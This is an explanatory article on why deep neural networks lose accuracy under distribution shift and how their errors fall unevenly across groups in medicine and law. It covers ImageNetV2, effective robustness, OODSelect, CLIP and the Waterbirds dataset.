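# Why deep neural networks fail on unfamiliar data, and how their errors fall unequally in medicine and law

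## What distribution shift and unequal error rates are

Distribution shift is a difference between a machine-learning model's training data and the data it receives in use. It can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner or a parliament rewrites the criminal code. The model's error rate then changes even though the model stays the same. Deep neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) arranged in layers, are prone to this problem. Their errors also tend to be uneven across groups. A network can be right much more often about one group of patients or defendants than about another, and a shift can create this difference even if the original tests found none.

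### Training and testing a classifier

A classifier is a model that assigns an input one label from a set. The input, X, might be a chest X-ray or the facts of a court case, and the label, Y, might be "pneumonia" or "claim dismissed". A neural network classifier computes a score for each label, usually between 0 and 1, which developers read as an estimate of P(Y|X), the probability of the label given the input.

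Training starts from N examples whose labels people already know. A loss function L turns each mistake into a number that grows with the size of the mistake, and an algorithm repeatedly nudges the parameters in whatever direction lowers the average:

(1/N) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(x_N), y_N)]

Here h(x) is the network's output for the input x. This is empirical risk minimisation, the standard way to train a network. The formula averages over examples and has no term for groups of people. *FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022), a set of tests for fairness in legal text processing, includes decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. About 60% of the training cases are in German, 35% in French and 5% in Italian. If the error rate on Italian cases rose by ten percentage points, the average would rise by only half a point, so training gives very little weight to those errors.

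A large network can memorise its training examples, so a low loss on them is weak evidence that it will perform well on new data. Developers therefore hold out some labelled examples as a test set and measure performance on them after training. The result is a good estimate of later performance only if later inputs X and labels Y come from the same joint probability distribution, P(X, Y), as the test set. Developers nearly always draw the test set at random from the same pool as the training data, as Lohn (2020) notes in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, so the test cannot show whether this condition will hold. Data from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution, and data from a different one are called out-of-distribution.

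According to *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019), the condition often fails in medicine, and the failure is hard to notice because new scans arrive in a clinic without the correct answers. The remedy is external validation, which means testing on data from an institution that supplied none of the training data. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology in which 81% did worse on external data.

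Lohn found that the performance of neural networks fell off gradually as inputs moved away from the training distribution, sometimes at a rate comparable to that of humans. He was testing the common claim that neural networks are brittle, meaning that they work well within some bounds and break just outside them.

### Four ways the data can change

The joint distribution factors in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y). Three of the standard kinds of distribution shift are each a change in one of these factors.

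In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, P(X), differs between training and use, but the relation between inputs and labels, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) lists differences in scanners and patient populations among the common causes. Castro and colleagues imagine a tumour-outlining model that a team develops on high-resolution scans of mostly older patients and a hospital then uses with ordinary scanners. They would call the change of scanner an acquisition shift and the change of age a population shift, but the terminology is not settled. A legal example comes from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, which mentions a criminal risk assessment that was developed on several hundred defendants in Ohio and that courts eventually used throughout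 the United States. Defendants elsewhere presumably differ in age and criminal record, which changes P(X). It is less certain that the same record carries the same risk in another state, as strict covariate shift requires.

Covariate shift would not harm a model that had learned P(Y|X) exactly, because P(Y|X) stays the same when the mix of inputs changes. Real networks only approximate it, and only where they have examples. They may also rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection with it elsewhere. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes a hip-fracture network that depended heavily on the model and brand of the X-ray machine. Its performance dropped significantly when researchers matched patients on such variables. Ordinary training selects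 shortcuts whenever they lower the average loss. Michel's thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out a partial repair, which is to weight each training example by how much more common its kind is in use than in training. This cannot help with kinds of input that the training data lack.

In **label shift**, or prevalence shift, the frequency of the labels, P(Y), changes while the appearance of each class, P(X|Y), stays fixed. Influenza spikes in winter, so P(Y) among coughing patients differs between January and July, though flu itself looks much the same to a classifier. Label shift also occurs if developers build a pretrial risk tool in a county where one in ten released defendants is rearrested and a court then uses it where one in fifty is, provided that those who are rearrested have similar characteristics in both places.

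Which description fits a task depends partly on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether someone could have changed the label by digitally editing the image beforehand. Such an edit could change a radiologist's outline of a tumour, so the image causes the label. It could not change a biopsy result, since in that case the disease causes the image, and it is reasonable to assume that the disease's appearance stays the same while its frequency changes. Court rulings are like the radiologist's outline, since the facts are supposed to produce the ruling.

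**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y|X), so the same input now calls for a different label. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a hazy pattern on chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. *ChronosLex* (2024) describes how legal concepts drift slowly with social attitudes to issues such as privacy, or change abruptly when a court overrules a precedent or a legislature amends a statute.

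Concept shift rarely occurs alone in real data. Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, trained language models to predict from the facts of Ukrainian civil and commercial cases whether the court would grant a claim, grant it in part or dismiss it. A large model trained on decisions from 2008–2013 reached a macro-F1 (a score out of 100 that gives every outcome equal weight) of 68.2 on later cases from the same period. On decisions from 2022–2026, after the full-scale Russian invasion, it reached 41.0. Ovcharov calls this concept drift, but martial law also brought new kinds of provision into the texts, and dismissals rose from about 22% of the pre-war dataset to a third of the wartime one, so P(X) and P(Y) changed too. A model trained on the wartime decisions scored 68.6 on the pre-war ones, higher than its 59.1 on cases from its own period. If the courts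 had only started to answer the same questions differently, a model trained on the new answers should do badly on the old cases. Ovcharov's explanation is that new statutes add to old ones more often than they replace them, which sounds closer to covariate shift.

**Subpopulation shift** is a change in the proportions of groups in the data, while the distribution within each group stays the same. Koh and colleagues write the data as a mixture, P = q₁P₁ + … + q_D P_D, where each P_d is the distribution for one group and q_d is that group's share. A skin-disease classifier trained mostly on white patients faces this shift in a clinic where most patients are black. A network trained on the Swiss decisions would face it if lawyers used it only in Ticino, because Italian cases would go from a twentieth of the data to nearly all of it. Average accuracy can hide poor performance on one group, so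 researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. A hospital that supplied no training data poses a harder problem, since the training mixture has no component for it.

Most distribution shifts combine several kinds of change. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a classifier of skin conditions on 12,024 cases from an American teledermatology service and then ran it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older. Even among patients of the same age and sex, several conditions were more or less common than in the American cases, and images of the same condition also differed. Mixed shifts are hard to correct because a fix for one kind of change does not work for another. According to *Automatic dataset shift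 identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), recalibrating a model's outputs can correct a change in prevalence only if nothing else has changed, methods that correct for a new scanner fail when prevalence changes, and the two kinds of change can look alike in the model's outputs.

An adversarial attack, unlike a natural shift of this sort, is meant to fool the model. The attacker computes a small modification of an input that causes a dramatic change in the output. Michel treats such attacks separately from shifts in a whole population of data, and they have their own literature and defences.

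### Thresholds and error rates

To turn a score into a decision, someone must choose a threshold above which the system reports a positive. Two error rates depend on this threshold. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives, such as ill patients, that the system misses. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives, such as healthy patients, that it wrongly flags. Doctors usually quote sensitivity, which is one minus the false negative rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

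AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a model's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Finlayson and colleagues cite a model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes. Its AUROC was 0.91 on data from the university hospital that supplied its training data and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital.

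AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would not change it, though the scores would now be badly wrong as probabilities. Calibration measures how accurate the scores are as probabilities. Among patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20% fall ill. Even a change for the better can make a model lose its calibration. Finlayson and colleagues describe cardiovascular risk predictions that became miscalibrated over time, most likely because more people were taking statins.

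To see how much a change in prevalence alone can matter, suppose two clinics each give 1,000 patients a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Clinic where 30% are ill | Clinic where 3% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 300 | 30 |
| Ill patients with a positive result | 270 | 27 |
| Healthy patients with a positive result | 70 | 97 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 270 of 340, or 79% | 27 of 124, or 22% |

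The model is the same in both clinics, and so are its sensitivity, its specificity and its overall accuracy, which is 90%. But a doctor who learned to trust positive results in the first clinic would be misled by nearly four out of five of them in the second.

This failure can be corrected without retraining if the new prevalence is known. When only P(Y) changes, Bayes' theorem gives the corrected probabilities, a procedure that *Shift Happens* (2021) calls prior probability adjustment. In the first clinic, the odds that a patient who tests positive is ill are 270 to 70, or 3.86. The odds of illness before any test fall from 30:70 to 3:97, a factor of about 0.072. Multiplying 3.86 by 0.072 gives odds of 0.28, equivalent to the 22% probability in the table.

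Rare outcomes cause the same problem in court. According to a bail-reform advocate's figures, quoted in The Appeal's *How a tool to help judges may be leading them astray*, 1% of defendants whom a pretrial tool flagged for violence in Cook County, Illinois, were rearrested for a new violent offence, compared with 0.5% of those it did not flag. At rates that low, even a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity would be right in only about 4 to 8% of its positive results. Rarity therefore explains much of why so few flagged defendants were rearrested, but the flag is also a weak predictor, since those defendants were only twice as likely to be rearrested as the others.

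### Bias and fairness gaps

The word "bias" is confusing because it has three different meanings. In statistics, it means systematic error, where an estimate is too high or too low on average. Applied to data, it means a skewed sample. Castro and colleagues point out that dermatologists send only suspicious-looking lesions for biopsy, so a collection of biopsied lesions does not represent skin lesions in general. In law and everyday speech, it means unequal treatment of people. Chalkidis and colleagues summarise direct discrimination in EU law as treating one person less favourably than others in a comparable situation on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, disability or age. Any of these can occur without the others. For example, a sample that accurately represents a discriminatory practice is not skewed, but a model that fits it well will reproduce the discrimination.

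A fairness gap is the difference in a specified error rate between two subgroups, such as the false negative rate for women minus that for men. When there are several groups, Schrouff and colleagues subtract the lowest value from the highest. In their skin study, the gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05% on the American cases, where one could reasonably have called the model fair, and 12.86% on the Colombian cases. Closing the gap in one rate can widen it in another, so a claim that a model is fair has little meaning unless it specifies the rate.

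Unequal error rates and distribution shift are related partly because a small subgroup supplies few training examples, so a model may fit it poorly even before the data changes. A shift can then affect groups unequally, either by bringing in more people for whom the model works badly or by changing the data for only some groups.

However, group size only partly explains unequal error rates. Chalkidis and colleagues compared groups on ten attributes, such as gender, region and area of law, and the smallest group had the worst results on only four of them. In cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the model did better for women than for men, even though women made up only 23% of the training cases with a known gender. Koh and colleagues used records of New York police stops to predict whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon actually had one. Predictions were worst for Black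 and Hispanic pedestrians, even though they accounted for more than 90% of the stops. Training models on just the groups with the worst results did not reduce the disparity. Koh and colleagues think the records for those groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

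## New test sets for ImageNet: how much accuracy is lost and what predicts the loss

Hospital and police records usually change in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell how much accuracy is lost to each change. Photographs of everyday objects are easier to study because anyone can check the labels, hundreds of trained models are free to download, and researchers can build new test sets to their own specifications. Much of the general knowledge about distribution shift therefore comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people sorted into 1,000 categories. Its training set has about 1.28 million images, and developers compare models by their accuracy on another 50,000. Accuracy is the share of images for which the model gives the correct label its highest score.

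### Rebuilding the test set by the original recipe

By 2018, developers had been tuning models against the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade, so the scores may have been inflated. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by making a new test set, ImageNetV2, as close to the old one as they could. They took candidate images from Flickr, the photo site the ImageNet team had used, and kept only pictures uploaded in a similar period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then selected the images that belonged to a given category from grids of 48 candidates.

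At least ten workers judged each image, and the share of them who selected it is called its selection frequency. The grids also contained some of the old test images, so Recht and colleagues could estimate selection frequencies for those too. They then sampled ten new images per category so that their selection frequencies matched those of the old images, and removed mislabelled images by hand. The finished set has 10,000 images.

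Every model did worse on the new test set. The table gives five of the results, starting with AlexNet, which began the deep-learning boom in image recognition in 2012.

| Model | Accuracy on the original test set | Accuracy on ImageNetV2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| NASNet-Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 |
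| PNASNet-Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

These are historical figures, for models that are now far behind the best. At the time, Recht and colleagues reckoned the loss as equal to about five years of progress. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and a simple formula predicted the new accuracy from the old:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

For ResNet-152 the formula gives 66.7%, and the true figure was 67.0%.

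### Why the scores fell

Chance cannot explain a drop this large, because with 10,000 images, random sampling would move a model's score by about one percentage point either way.

The newest models tended to lose the least accuracy. A slope of 1.11 means that each extra point on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one. Most researchers would have expected overuse of the old test set to explain the losses, but if developers had fitted their models to quirks of the old images, the newest models should have lost the most, since they followed the longest period of tuning. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that overuse had lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount, but they thought it more likely that the new images were harder.

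To test how much image selection mattered, the researchers built two more test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled candidates. In one, the average selection frequency was 93%, and models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. In the other, it was 85%, and models scored 3.2 points lower. ImageNetV2 itself had an average of 73% and a drop of 11.8 points. A detail of the data cleaning therefore changed accuracy by 14 points, which is about the range across nearly all the convolutional networks (the standard type for images at the time) developed since AlexNet.

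The old test images had an average selection frequency of 71%, slightly below that of ImageNetV2, so the new images should, if anything, have been a little easier. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces much of the accuracy drop to noise in the measured frequencies. Each frequency was based on only about ten workers, and the pool of raw search results contained many poor images. Some of these got into the new test set because they happened to be shown to generous workers, so the set's true selection frequencies were lower than the measured ones. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of the drop unexplained. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the new test was harder than Recht and colleagues had intended, though not noticeably harder for people, who score about the same on both sets.

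ObjectNet, a test set that Barbu, Mayo and colleagues built in 2019, deliberately varies how objects are photographed. People usually photograph a chair upright, from the front and in a room where chairs belong, and a network can learn these patterns as shortcuts. Barbu and colleagues paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, with random instructions about background, rotation and viewpoint, so a chair might lie on its side on a bed. ObjectNet has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet's categories. On the overlapping categories, the accuracy of models at the time was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. Ali Borji later questioned some of the labels but still found a substantial drop after allowing for the problems.

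### Effective robustness

Suppose that a new training method raises a model's accuracy on ObjectNet by three points. It may have made the model more robust, or it may have made the model better at recognising objects in general, in which case the ObjectNet score would have risen anyway. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced a measure that separates the two. They fit a curve, β, to the results of ordinary models, which gives the out-of-distribution accuracy that one would expect from a given in-distribution accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

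ρ(f) = out-of-distribution accuracy of f − β(in-distribution accuracy of f)

In their paper's hypothetical example, model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and model B scores 90% and 76%. If the shifted test were ImageNetV2, the formula from Recht and colleagues could serve as β.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Expected accuracy after the shift | 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% | 1.11 × 90 − 20.2 = 79.7% |
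| Actual accuracy after the shift | 75% | 76% |
| Effective robustness | +6.4 points | −3.7 points |

Model B is still the better choice for someone who only wants the most correct answers on the shifted data. Model A does something that ordinary progress would not have produced, which matters more to a researcher looking for a cure. (Taori and colleagues fit their curve on a stretched scale, so their own figures would differ a little, especially for a model as accurate as B.)

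A model can also gain effective robustness while losing accuracy on shifted data, if its accuracy on the original test drops enough that it was expected to do even worse. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, gave an average of 6.7 points of effective robustness on one test made from similar-looking video frames. But on the hardest frames of that test, adversarially trained versions of a common network were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary version. Taori and colleagues therefore say that a useful method should also raise accuracy on the shifted data.

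They applied the measure to 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Most conditions were synthetic, meaning a program had altered existing test images by adding noise, blur, artificial fog or an adversarial pattern. Synthetic tests are easy to make, and researchers had developed many training methods that did well on them. Seven of the shifts were natural, meaning the images were unaltered, and these included ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and frames from videos.

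Robustness to the synthetic changes rarely carried over to new images. Among models with some special training, the correlation between effective robustness to image corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. For adversarial attacks, it was −0.05. There were exceptions. Combining two methods that train on artificially altered images gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. This may be because the alterations resemble a change of artistic style more than they resemble the differences between one photograph and another.

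Some methods estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled data from signs such as its confidence or its agreement with other models. A hospital would need such a method if it wanted a warning of lost accuracy before its doctors had checked the results. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these methods using 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. Here too, most methods did well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts.

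In the study by Taori and colleagues, only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural shifts, and it helped unevenly. One network trained on an additional 300 million images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 expected from its standard accuracy. Another network trained on the same images had slightly negative effective robustness. Quantity alone did not seem to explain the benefit, because cutting the ImageNet training set to as little as a thirty-second of its size lowered accuracy on both the old and the new test but left effective robustness unchanged.

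### Accuracy on the line

The close relation between old and new accuracy is common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to the latest networks. For each pair of datasets, they plotted the models' in-distribution accuracy against their out-of-distribution accuracy, and the points lay close to a straight line. From ImageNet to ImageNetV2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models (R² = 0.996). The figure was 98.4% for satellite images from later years and 88.1% among pretrained models for wildlife photographs from new cameras. More training data, longer training or a different network size changed a model's accuracy on both datasets but kept it on the same line.

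The axes of these plots use the probit scale, which stretches the distances near 0% and 100%. On an ordinary scale a line would have to bend as it approached either limit. Recht and colleagues had already suggested a simple model of how a line could arise on this scale. Suppose that each image has a difficulty, that difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that each classifier has a single level of skill, s. If the chance of a correct answer depends only on skill minus difficulty, and rises with it along the cumulative bell curve Φ, the overall accuracy is

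accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale, which undoes Φ, accuracy on any such test is a linear function of skill, so accuracy on one test is also a linear function of accuracy on another. If the mean difficulty is 0 on the old test and 0.5 on the new one, with a variance of 1 on both, a classifier with a skill of 1 falls from 76.0% to 63.8%, and one with a skill of 1.5 falls from 85.6% to 76.0%. The better classifier loses less accuracy, as in the ImageNet results.

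Recht and colleagues offered this as an illustration and did not claim it was the true explanation. It makes the strong assumption that the same images are hard for every classifier, so a more skilful one is more likely to classify any given image correctly. Shortcuts would break this assumption, because a network that had learned to recognise cows by the grass under them might be excellent on average but worse than a crude network on cows at the beach.

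Because the points lay on a line, Miller and colleagues inferred that models with higher in-distribution accuracy reliably have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. Many researchers went further and concluded that shortcuts seldom do harm in practice. If that were right, a hospital choosing between two models could take the one with the better average score. It would still have to expect lower accuracy on new data, because even a model exactly on the line can be 11 points less accurate there.

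Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions, such as tissue slides from a new hospital, on which models with equal in-distribution scores could have very different accuracy. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found several datasets on which higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. They argued that earlier studies may have accidentally missed such cases, which a wider selection of models revealed.

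### OODSelect and the images on which better models do worse

A more serious problem is that the line can hold for a dataset as a whole but fail for part of it. For example, three models could score 80%, 85% and 90% in-distribution and 60%, 65% and 70% on new data, so that the ranking carries over. Their scores could still be 65%, 80% and 95% on one half of the new images and 55%, 50% and 45% on the other. The best model overall would then be the worst on the second half, and the average would not show it.

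In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a procedure called OODSelect to look for such groups of images. They found the largest effect in chest X-rays, where the task was to say whether an image showed any abnormality. The training images came from four public collections, and the 71,433 new images came from a fifth, supplied by a single institution.

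1. Train a large number of varied models on the same training data, and measure the in-distribution accuracy of each. There were 1,800 models for the X-rays and up to 4,200 for other datasets.
2. Run every model on every new image, and record a 1 for a right answer and a 0 for a wrong one.
3. Choose a number of images, S, and search for the group of that size on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with in-distribution accuracy. Trying every group would take far too long, so the program gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually. It minimises the correlation plus a penalty, λ × (S − sum of the weights)², which keeps the total weight close to S.
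4. Test the chosen group on models that played no part in the search. The search uses 60% of the models, another 20% help to choose its settings, and the final correlation comes from the remaining 20%.

The last step is essential because, with tens of thousands of images to choose from, a program could probably find a group on which any given set of models happened to rank in reverse. Other models would be unlikely to rank in reverse on the same images by chance. The X-ray result also held when the search and the final test used different families of networks.

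Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the test on the images that the most models had misclassified, to distinguish reversed images from merely hard ones. Weaker models tend to get a reversed image right, while stronger ones get it wrong. If nearly every model fails on an image because it is blurred or mislabeled, strong and weak models do equally badly on it, and the correlation should be about zero. It was zero for small groups of X-rays. For a group of 7,500 it reached −0.44, so the test does not separate the two kinds of image perfectly, but the OODSelect group of the same size had a correlation of −0.98. Random groups of that size had a correlation of 0.84, much like the full dataset.

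In a collection of wildlife camera photographs, the reversed images included bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared. The images left out tended to show a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight, as in the training data.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, summed up the findings for MIT News by saying that the model with the best average could be the worst model for 6–75% of the new data (Jarvis, 2026, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*). The percentages are the sizes of the largest groups that OODSelect found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, from 6% in a set of sketches of objects to 75% in the X-rays. A correlation of −0.3 is only a moderate tendency for better models to do worse, so her statement is too strong as a description of every dataset.

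On a group of 40,000 X-rays, or 56% of the new images, the correlation was −0.97. The rank correlation, which considers only the order of the models, was −0.98, so the ranking was almost completely reversed. With 55,000 images, about three-quarters of the total, the correlation weakened to −0.46. For the sketches, the rank correlation in the 6% group was 0.35, so the better models still tended to score higher. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that this group may be too small and noisy to be informative.

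In the X-ray result, 39% of the group had no abnormality, compared with 38% of all the new patients. The result therefore isn't explained by the group being mostly healthy, which would have favored models that rarely report an abnormality. The group differed from the rest in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura (the lining of the lungs) and on those with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity.

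OODSelect does not identify the shortcut responsible, and Salaudeen and colleagues think that many of the features networks use are invisible to people. Part of the reversal may also have nothing to do with shortcuts. The five X-ray collections had different labelling guidelines. A model that had thoroughly learned the conventions of the first four could score lower on the fifth for that reason alone, which would be a concept shift.

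### Do the usual benchmarks test for shortcuts?

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that accuracy on the line is a sign of a poor test. A shortcut harms a model only if the link between the shortcut and the label weakens or reverses in the new data. If the link holds, the model that exploits it most will do best on both tests, and the models' scores will fall on a line. The researchers derived the conditions under which a shift can expose a model's reliance on shortcuts, and showed that the line disappears when those conditions are met. Most of the leading datasets they examined still had the line, so they consider those datasets misspecified.

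Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses a model that detects collapsed lungs to illustrate the problem. Many of the X-rays showing a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it. A model could score well by detecting the tube but miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Testing it on a second hospital's X-rays would not reveal this if most of the collapsed lungs in them also had tubes.

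Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge a reasonable reply in the OODSelect paper, which is that a correlation that holds in every hospital tested is perhaps not spurious, and a model may as well use it. They answer that some correlations, such as the link between occupation and gender, hold nearly everywhere and still harm the people who do not fit them. The patient without a chest tube is in the same position. Still, benchmarks chosen because accuracy on the line fails would show how bad the damage is when a shortcut breaks down, but not how often that happens, and a hospital deciding whether to buy a model needs to know both.

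### What large-scale pretraining changed

Taori and colleagues had found only small gains from extra data. Larger gains came in 2021 with CLIP, an early foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks). Radford and colleagues at OpenAI described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP learned to match 400 million pictures from the internet with their captions. It classifies an image by picking the closest match among phrases such as "a photo of a dog". This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on ImageNet's own examples. Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with ResNet-101, a conventional network with the same accuracy on ImageNet.

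| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because a ResNet got them wrong) | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The formula for ImageNetV2 predicts a score of 64.4% for a model with 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet. ResNet-101 scored almost exactly that, while CLIP scored 5.7 points above the prediction, a margin called effective robustness. CLIP's gain on ObjectNet was far larger. Its result on ImageNet-A is less impressive than it looks, because the makers of that test set chose images that a close relative of ResNet-101 got wrong. Taori and colleagues had already found that ordinary models slightly better than that relative improved very quickly on ImageNet-A, by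 at least eight points for every point on ImageNet.

When Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP to ImageNet's training images, its ImageNet accuracy rose by about nine points, but its average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly. The gain was apparently specific to the kind of picture in ImageNet.

The largest version of SigLIP 2, a later model of the same type from Tschannen and colleagues at Google (2025), scores about 85% on ImageNet, 80% on ImageNetV2 and 88% on ObjectNet. The large gap on ObjectNet has mostly closed, although the comparison is rough because ObjectNet scores cover only the 113 categories it shares with ImageNet. A gap of about five points remains on ImageNetV2, roughly half of what the best models lost in 2019. Researchers still use these tests to study how CLIP performs on new data. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), for example, includes ImageNetV2,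 ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R among its natural shifts.

These datasets may no longer be out-of-distribution for such models, because some of the test images, or copies of them, may be among the hundreds of millions of pictures a model learned from. Radford and colleagues searched for duplicates in 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%, which rarely changed accuracy by more than a tenth of a percentage point. They found no duplicates for ObjectNet, whose photographs were new. This is good evidence that CLIP had not simply memorised the answers. Developers who collected training data later were more likely to pick up test images that were by then online.

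Even without any copies, a collection taken from the whole internet contains many sketches, paintings and oddly placed chairs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained CLIP models on web images from which they had removed either the natural photographs or the artistic renditions. They concluded that a significant part of CLIP's performance on a style comes from training on examples of that style. This may not matter to users if the training data cover the kinds of images they need the model for. But it makes success on ImageNet-R poor evidence of how a model will perform on data that are rare on the internet, such as scans from a hospital's new machine.

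Salaudeen and colleagues had the same difficulty interpreting their results for zero-shot vision-language models, the family that includes CLIP, on the images OODSelect had picked out. The reversal disappeared, and models that were better on the original data were also better on the selected images, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00 depending on the dataset, and 0.94 for the X-rays. They caution against reading this as robustness to shortcuts. The models had not been trained specifically on either set of images, so both may have been equally unfamiliar. Alternatively, the models may have seen all of the images before, since many of the datasets are public.

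## Waterbirds: a network that classifies birds by their background

It is often unclear which shortcut a network has learned from real images. To study a shortcut directly, researchers build one into a dataset, so that they know what it is and which images it fails on. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, did this with Waterbirds, which has become a standard test of methods for removing shortcuts.

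### The dataset

Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, regardless of the background. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show the ocean or a lake, and the land backgrounds show forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. The other 5% are mismatched, such as gulls in a bamboo forest.

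*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) gives the number of training images in each group and the test accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, after ordinary training. The table compares the network with a hypothetical rule that answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water.

| Group | Training images | Accuracy of the background rule | Test accuracy of the network |
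|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0% | 77.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0% | 57.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 100% | 93.6% |

The rule is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (3,498 + 1,057), or 95%. The test set has 5,794 images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), and half the birds of each type have a mismatched background. The rule scores 50% on that set and 0% on the mismatched birds alone.

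The real network falls between this rule and a perfect bird classifier. It does worst on waterbirds on land, perhaps partly because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so "landbird" is the better guess when the evidence is unclear.

Early in training, a network can come very close to classifying birds by background alone. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, an ordinary network had 6.7% accuracy on its worst group after one pass through the training images. After 300 passes, it classified every training image correctly, including the mismatched ones, but its accuracy on the worst group in the test set was still only 60.0%. It had apparently memorised the mismatched training images without learning to rely on the bird.

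### Simplicity bias

The network's reliance on the background is odd, because only the bird predicts the label perfectly. A common explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to fit patterns that are easy to learn and neglect harder ones. Colour and coarse texture are enough to tell forest from open water, but telling a gull from a crow takes finer detail.

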